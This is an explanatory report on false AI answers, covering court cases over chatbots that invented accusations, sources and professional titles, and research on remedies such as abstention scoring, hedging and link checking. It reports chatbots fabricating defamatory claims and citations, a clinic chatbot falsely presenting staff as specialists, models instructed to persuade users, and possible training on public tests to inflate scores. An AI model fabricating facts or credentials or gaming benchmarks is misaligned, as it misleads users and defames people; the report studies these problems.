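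The Berlin and Munich courts applied different legal tests to different facts. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, so the Berlin court asked whether users would connect Google's business with the perfumes. Other websites had compared the perfumes, whereas no linked page had connected the Munich publisher with the companies in the scam warning. A court could largely reconcile the two results by holding Google responsible for what an overview adds but not for what it accurately repeats. However, the Munich court also held Google responsible for complaints that the overview may have reworded from customer reviews.

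The two courts disagree about Google's control over the answers. The Munich judges stressed that Google runs the algorithms, while the Berlin judges stressed that it doesn't steer the content of any particular answer. Both descriptions are accurate, but I find the Munich approach more convincing for invented claims, because only Google is in a position to prevent them.

Vetrugno sees German rulings converging on liability, and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm alongside the Munich one. The Berlin decision fits that pattern less well. The Frankfurt case, from September 2025, is the most closely related to medicine. A doctors' association complained that an AI Overview misdescribed penis-lengthening surgery. The court accepted that false overviews could in principle break competition law, but rejected the complaint because it did not consider the text false when read as a whole.

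### Starbuck v. Google

The American activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck sued Google for $15 million in October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. His complaint lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made about him between 14 August and 17 October that year. These allegedly included claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, had taken part in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, had abused an ex-wife, although he has no ex-wife, and had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck also alleges that the tools invented sources for these claims.

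A Google spokesperson responded that the issues mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, an earlier chatbot, and that the company had addressed those in 2023. The 22 statements all date from 2025, so the response doesn't cover them. In court, Google has not argued that any of them is true.

On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The ruling is weak evidence of who will win, because at this stage a Delaware judge has to accept the factual allegations as true and let the case continue if success is "reasonably conceivable". Federal courts set a higher bar.

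That low bar helps Starbuck most where his evidence comes from the chatbot itself. He alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he can't call the AI a habitual fabricator and then rely on its statements. Without evidence, Adams wouldn't rule out that the AI could report accurately on its own design and users. That may be correct on a motion to dismiss, but these admissions are very weak evidence. A model generates an exact user count the same way it generates a docket number. Google's own records would be a far better source.

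Starbuck still has to prove that other people received the statements, which is difficult. Two people approached him about things Google's AI had told them, and his lawyer conceded that they would probably have to be named and questioned.

Because the parties treat him as a public figure, he must also prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He needs clear and convincing evidence of this about the people at Google responsible for the publication. His best argument is that he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August, before any of the 22 statements. The judge hasn't seen those letters, but if they described the same falsehoods and the responsible staff did nothing, that would be evidence of recklessness.

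Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over its chatbot. They settled in August 2025, so that case produced no ruling on who is responsible.

### Disclaimers and fault

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money. The court ruled for OpenAI partly because the company had warned that ChatGPT could be wrong. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, and that this journalist had not believed it.

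Google relied heavily on *Walters*, but Adams found that the case didn't help Google at this stage. The Georgia judge had evidence of what the journalist saw, but in Starbuck's case nobody had yet established what warnings Google showed, how prominent they were, or whether people who asked about Starbuck saw them. Delaware law also doesn't require that a recipient believed the statement.

A company can cite a disclaimer as evidence that no reasonable reader would take an answer as fact, and that the company wasn't indifferent to the truth. Both arguments are stronger when the warning is specific. A notice on every answer that AI can make mistakes gives readers no reason to doubt one answer more than another. It also does little to protect a company that already knows a particular claim is false. Researchers have also tested whether such notices change what readers do.

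Differences in fault requirements may matter even more than disclaimers:

| | Munich injunction | US claim by a public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Not required | Knowledge of falsity, or reckless disregard for the truth |
| Who has to prove whether the statement is true | Google, for factual claims that seriously damage a reputation | The person suing |
| Usual aim | To stop the statement | Damages |

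An American public figure suing over a false AI answer has to show that a person was at fault, because a model has no state of mind. Few people at the company will have seen the answer before a user does, so a complaint to the company is the natural starting point for proving malice. A private individual in the US faces a lower standard, often negligence, but still has to show some fault.

### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

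Section 230, a US law from 1996, is the main legal protection for online platforms. It prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people defamed in a Facebook post generally can't sue Facebook. But the law counts anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it, and that seems to include a company whose model writes a new accusation.

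The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion of the Starbuck case with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, covers why Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. I think this is probably right for fabrications like the ones Starbuck alleges. It is less clear for a summary that accurately repeats a defamatory web page, because someone else provided the substance.

The Delaware ruling doesn't settle who is legally responsible for a false AI answer. Google's three arguments concerned damages, malice, and whether anyone had received the statements. None concerned Section 230. For its motion, Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether it can.

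### Why defamation law doesn't protect medical or scientific opinion

In Delaware, as elsewhere, a defamatory statement has to refer to the person suing. The false statement in the invented migraine example, "Neurologists agree that Supplement A may be worth trying," identifies no neurologist and damages nobody's reputation, and a scientific consensus cannot sue for defamation.

A supplement maker might have a defamation claim if a chatbot falsely said that its product caused liver failure, but it has no reason to complain if the chatbot exaggerates the product's benefits. Defamation law therefore gives AI companies a reason to fix errors that hurt businesses and well-known people, but almost no reason to fix errors that make a treatment sound better than it is.

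US courts are reluctant to get involved in scientific disagreements. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a federal appeals court held that a company couldn't sue over a journal article's contested conclusions about its lung drug. The judges thought scientists should settle such disputes through further research.

A reader who was harmed would need a different kind of claim, and each has its own obstacles.

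To win a **negligence** claim, the reader has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to meet it, and so caused the injury. The man who poisoned himself with bromide would have struggled to prove causation, because his doctors never saw what ChatGPT had told him. It is also uncertain whether the company owes a duty of care. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and a US appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. But that publisher hadn't written the book, so a company whose own system wrote the advice is in a weaker position, for much the same reason as Google was in Munich.

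Negligence claims are easier when a business gives wrong information about its own services. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline pointed out that another page of its website had the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have had to check one page against another.

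**Consumer protection.** On 12 May 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm, Germany, treated a chatbot's false answers as the conduct of the beauty clinic that ran it, and ordered the clinic to stop. The chatbot had told users that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles they didn't hold (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). The clinic had already told the chatbot to answer neutrally and added a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the ruling with the Canadian case. The ruling isn't final, since the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (CMS, *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH*, 2026).

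A big advantage of this route is that a consumer association or regulator can sue without finding an injured person. But it works best against a business that misdescribes what it sells, and is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that misreports someone else's migraine research.

Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed in 2025, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in it. The case later settled. A false medical answer could count as either a design defect or an expressed idea.

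The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. But according to its preamble, information itself is not a product. In an earlier case, *KRONE* (2021), a reader had a toxic reaction after following an Austrian newspaper's health column, which said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours when it should have said minutes. The EU's top court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Lawyers will probably argue about whether a chatbot's advice is more like that column or a fault in a machine.

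### AI that poses as a licensed professional

The Hamm clinic's chatbot gave real people false titles. Some US states have passed laws about AI systems whose output states or implies that the system itself holds a professional licence.

California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, extends existing rules on healthcare titles to companies that develop or deploy AI systems. A system's advertising and functions may not use terms, letters or phrases that imply that a licensed human professional is providing the care or advice. Calling a chatbot "Dr" or putting "MD" after its name could break the rule. Each prohibited use counts as a separate violation, and the state's healthcare licensing boards enforce the law.

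Nevada passed a narrower law in 2025 that forbids AI providers from claiming their systems can provide mental or behavioural healthcare. Each violation can cost up to $15,000.

Regulators can also use ordinary consumer law. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools, including chatbots that posed as licensed professionals. The Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a human lawyer. An order finalized in February 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence.

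The title laws address a real danger, because even a small language model deferred heavily to a "board-certified physician" in one experiment, and patients have good reason to do the same. But the laws don't require the advice to be accurate. A chatbot that says it is an AI can give the wrong dose in flawless clinical prose and still comply with California's AB 489, as long as nothing implies that a licensed person is behind it. AB 489 also covers only healthcare, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that sounds like a lawyer.

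## What reduces the problem?

The threat of a lawsuit gives AI companies a reason to prevent some false answers, but not a way to do it. Most of the methods researchers have tested help, though they usually have drawbacks, such as losing some right answers along with the wrong ones.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Ordinary scoring rewards guessing, so one remedy is to penalize wrong answers more than abstentions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four models with 4,326 short factual questions. They began with a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't.

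The published scores imply these results per hundred questions:

| Model | Right, without safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers by about a third for Claude and two-thirds for the other models. Every model also lost some right answers, and each question took three calls to the model instead of one. The safeguard can't catch a mistake that the model makes twice.

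All four models would have dropped on an ordinary leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues also tested their proposal to state the marking scheme in the question. When the prompt said that abstaining would earn half credit, the models' net scores (right answers minus wrong ones) rose even without the safeguard, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok 4. So models can adjust to the stakes to some extent. But when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to decline every question.

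Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helped when wrong answers carried no penalty. But in that condition they had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which is a different method.

People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. It is uncertain whether better benchmark scoring would change the products people use. The benchmark introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) already deducts points for wrong answers, but nobody can tell how much of the later improvement in models it caused.

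Developers can build the same penalty into training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that most such methods fix in advance how confident the model must be to answer, so it needs the same confidence for a question about a film as for one about a drug dose. An earlier attempt to let the prompt set this threshold failed because the model behaved much the same at every setting.

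*CalibraRL* (2026) adapts this kind of training to models that answer from retrieved documents. The training discourages both wrong answers and unhelpful abstention when the documents contain the answer. It estimates confidence from the average probability of the pieces of text in the answer. This may not work for invented references, because the small models in Mason and Anand's test generated them with less apparent uncertainty than real ones.

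### Hedging only the doubtful answers

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that a model should word its answers to show how sure it is, rather than either stating them as certain or declining to answer.

Hedges have to be selective, as this invented example shows. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 75 right. Its confidence is fairly high for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and low for the other 40, of which 21 are right.

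| Policy | Wrong answers stated flatly | Right answers withheld | Chance of error in a hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| State everything flatly | 25 | 0 | (no hedges) |
| Hedge everything | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Abstain when unsure | 6 | 21 | (no hedges) |
| Hedge when unsure | 6 | 0 | 48% |

Hedging every answer misleads readers least, because no false answer sounds certain. But readers then can't use the hedges to decide which answers to doubt, so they must check all 100 answers to find the 25 errors. If the model hedges only when unsure, readers can find 19 of the errors by checking the 40 hedged answers, but the other six errors still sound certain.

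The confidence in this example separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.74. Yona and colleagues found values between 0.70 and 0.85 in published work on factual questions. They simulated a model with an AUC of 0.71 that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5% by abstaining, the model had to withhold 52% of its valid answers. At an AUC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

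A more modest target means losing fewer right answers. With the safeguard of answering twice, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on the questions it answered fell from 28% to 13%, and it lost 14% of its right answers.

Yona and colleagues propose that when a model says "I am confident", it should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Researchers can check this without knowing the correct answer, which makes it an easier goal than eliminating errors. But a model that consistently gave the same wrong answer would still express confidence in it, and only better knowledge would help with those errors.

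It is hard to train a model to match its wording to its confidence. If the training examples include "I'm not sure" about a fact the model knows, it learns to express false doubt, and what it knows keeps changing during training. It might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare. Yona and colleagues cite promising experiments with prompts and further training, but their paper is an argument and doesn't test a product. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's confidence helped readers judge answers but didn't help them find better ones.

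The proposal by Yona and colleagues also covers only questions with a clear right answer. It explicitly excludes contested claims, so it doesn't address answers that misreport how far experts agree. Instructing a model to preserve a source's level of certainty is easier, but in rewriting tests by Belem and colleagues, this removed only part of the distortion.

### Does the cited page exist?

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) measures how often commercial systems cite web addresses that don't work. The researchers' program requests each page and, if it doesn't load, looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. A saved copy means the page once existed. If there is no copy, the researchers count the address as invented.

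They applied this to the answers ten systems gave to 100 research questions. Between 5% and 18% of the links didn't load, and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. The table shows a selection.

| System | Links per question | Didn't load | Apparently invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
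| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 5.4% | 5.4% |

The system that cited the most links also had the largest share of invented ones, so a long list of links was no sign of reliability. The last two columns also suggest that the systems need different fixes. Most of OpenAI deep research's dead links had once been real, so a more up-to-date search index would help. All of GPT-4.1's dead links were apparently invented, which suggests that it wasn't taking them from search results.

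A second test covered 168,021 links in answers to expert-written questions in 32 fields. In health, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed to load, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5's figure was 4.0%. Newer models have since replaced all three models.

Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented pages lower bounds. That is doubtful, because they would count a real page as invented if the archive had never saved it.

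Models give far fewer broken links when they can check their links with a program called urlhealth and correct them before finishing. On 435 questions, the share of links that didn't load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table of outcomes gives 2.4% instead of 0.6% for GPT-5.1, which is still a large drop. These improvements are among the biggest from any remedy tested, and the program is 83 lines of code.

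Correction takes extra time, and Claude averaged four rounds of it. The program couldn't classify 10 to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers were still dead.

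Rao and colleagues also suggest preventing invented links altogether by letting a system cite only pages it has actually opened. They haven't tested this.

### Looking up a court case

Lawyers can run a similar check on precedents. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit that publishes court records. A user pastes a citation into one of them, Citation Lookup, and gets the case it points to. This would probably have exposed *Varghese*, the fake precedent in *Mata*, in seconds.

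Citation Lookup handles one citation at a time. Developers can connect their software to a version that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations and flags any it can't find. A flagged citation needs further checking but may still be real, because no collection is complete. The project also lets some AI assistants search its records, so they can retrieve real cases instead of inventing plausible ones.

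A real case may no longer be good law. Paid services have long tracked which decisions later courts overturned, and the Free Law Project is building a free equivalent and testing it on examples prepared with more than 80 volunteer legal experts. Hicks doesn't say how many errors any of these tools catch in practice. She also cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points in a brief that the client didn't need to concede. Catching that kind of mistake takes a lawyer who knows the case, because a citation check can't find it.

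### Does the source support the claim?

A chatbot might write that the national guideline "strongly recommends" Supplement A and link to the guideline. The page loads and has the right title, but its wording is "may be considered". Urlhealth would pass this link because it tests the address without checking the claim. Citation Lookup has the same limit, and Hicks is clear that someone still has to read the case.

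Automatically correcting dead links could hide a problem. A model that writes a claim and then finds that its link is dead can keep the claim and try other addresses until one loads. Readers then lose the warning that a dead link gives, and the new page may be no better as evidence. Rao and colleagues didn't measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, propose that deep research agents record the evidence for each claim as they work. The record would link a claim to particular passages, show the reasoning steps in between, and label each passage as supporting or contradicting the claim. They suggest four measures, which an invented report on Supplement A can illustrate:

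| Measure | What it asks | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | How many claims have a complete trail to a source? | 8 of 10 claims, or 80% |
| Provenance soundness | How many citations really support their claim? | 9 of 12 citations, or 75% |
| Contradiction transparency | How many conflicts between sources does the report mention? | 1 of 4 conflicts, or 25% |
| Audit effort | How long does an expert need to check a claim? | 3 minutes on average |

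A link checker can't measure soundness. Contradiction transparency matters most for expert consensus, because it would expose a report that plays down a dispute. But it counts only conflicts among the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that found only one side would have nothing to disclose. It also counts conflicts between documents rather than between experts, so a panel that split nine to six could look the same as one that split fourteen to one.

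Rasheed and colleagues say that checking a report by hand can take more work than writing it, but that software can check a structured record in milliseconds per claim. But the software has to judge whether a passage supports a claim, and automatic graders like the one Hirsch and colleagues used still make mistakes.

This is still a proposal. Few people check links now, and nobody has shown that readers would open such a record or make better judgments if they did.

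### Disclaimers

Disclaimers are easy to add, and companies used to include them in health answers more often. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each, from February to April 2025. They counted how many answers said that the model is not a doctor or can't replace professional advice. The share was 26.3% for the 2022 model, 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included no disclaimers.

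The decline is probably real, but the starting point comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor, which may be more useful than a reminder that the writer is an AI. They used the models through developer interfaces, which don't show the permanent notice that appears below a chat window. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the models of late 2026.

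It isn't clear that disclaimers help readers much. A disclaimer on every answer, like a hedge on every answer, doesn't show readers which answers are doubtful. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small study of 52 people, found no significant difference between placing a disclaimer above a text, below it in bold, below it in ordinary type or nowhere. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence in the information. This evidence is weak, because people who had seen no disclaimer still rated its influence on them at 3.12 out of 5, which suggests that the question measured very little.

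Fuller warnings change attitudes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 US adults either to see the usual one-line notice or to work through a set of cards about the risks of language models. The cards gave examples of bad answers, and participants rated how important each risk was. Everyone then read the same five health conversations, with answers by GPT-5.2.

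Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 with the one-line notice and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. Adding an explanation of how models work made no clear difference. After reading the cards, people were less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but no less inclined to prefer one for companionship when they felt lonely.

The cards didn't make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot. Those who already knew more about AI gained some confidence, while those who were less fond of analytical thinking lost some. The experiment also can't show whether the drop in trust was an improvement, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether people accepted fewer bad answers or just fewer answers overall. And since every participant saw at least the one-line notice, the experiment can't show whether the notice itself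 has any effect.

### A short lesson in AI literacy

A much shorter warning worked well against deliberate persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, September 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their view on a political question, talked with a model instructed to change that view, and then gave their view again. The first experiment used GPT-4.1 and housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 and fifteen other topics.

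Some participants first read a few sentences warning that models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present only one side. This warning cut the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. The change was small even without a warning, at about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning's estimated effect was about 2 points. Also telling people which way the model would argue had no detectable additional effect.

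Overall trust in generative AI fell by less than a point out of 100, which could be chance. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people kept trusting accurate answers. The experiments used models only to persuade people, so they couldn't show whether the warning would make people reject good advice. Orchinik and Rand say future work should look at helpful persuasion and factual beliefs, neither of which they tested.

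The warning was also true every time, and people read it just before a single conversation. In everyday use, most answers are honest attempts, and people may soon stop reading a notice they see every day. A fairer test would show the same warning before a mix of right and wrong health answers and count how many of each people accepted. A good warning would lead people to accept fewer wrong answers without much affecting how many right ones they accept.

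### Reporting, outside tests and access

A reporting channel works only if somebody notices the error and has a reason to report it, which is less likely in medicine than in court. Chatbots could have a reporting system like the one for medicines, in which a doctor who suspects that an AI answer harmed someone files a report with the conversation attached. Such a record could have shown what ChatGPT told the man with bromide poisoning. Nobody appears to have tried this for chatbots on any significant scale, and it would miss every case in which the doctor never learns that the patient used one.

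The company also has to act on a report. In the Munich case, a similar overview appeared even after the publisher had complained.

Outside tests can catch mistakes without waiting for someone to complain. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists need their own benchmark tests for AI tools* argues that people who use AI for a particular job should test it on that job. It quotes the researcher Nick McGreivy, who compares letting developers judge their own tools to letting drug companies decide whether their own drugs go on sale. Researchers at Stanford and DeepMind want small tests of specific tasks, starting where mistakes would do the most damage.

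Testers need material they can check. American legal benchmarks rely on the federal courts because those courts keep their filings in one place, but state courts hear the vast majority of cases. Hicks reports that the Free Law Project will soon add filings from courts in five states.

Developers can also train a model on a published test, which would make its score meaningless. Artificial Analysis guards against this by keeping some of its questions private. In October 2026 it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions, and the averages differed by only 0.2 points. So there was little sign of cheating, but the test covers factual recall, not how well models describe expert opinion.

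Outsiders can measure what a system does but often can't find out why. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell which design changes had removed the disclaimers. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's deep research agent invented few links because it cited pages it had visited, but they couldn't confirm it. A log of the pages a system opened would let researchers check this without exposing any user's conversation.

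Testing the remedies on real users requires more cooperation. A company could show selective hedges to a random half of its users and let independent researchers compare how often each group opened the sources or asked a follow-up question. To find out whether the hedges prevented any harm, the researchers would also have to ask some consenting users what they did next.
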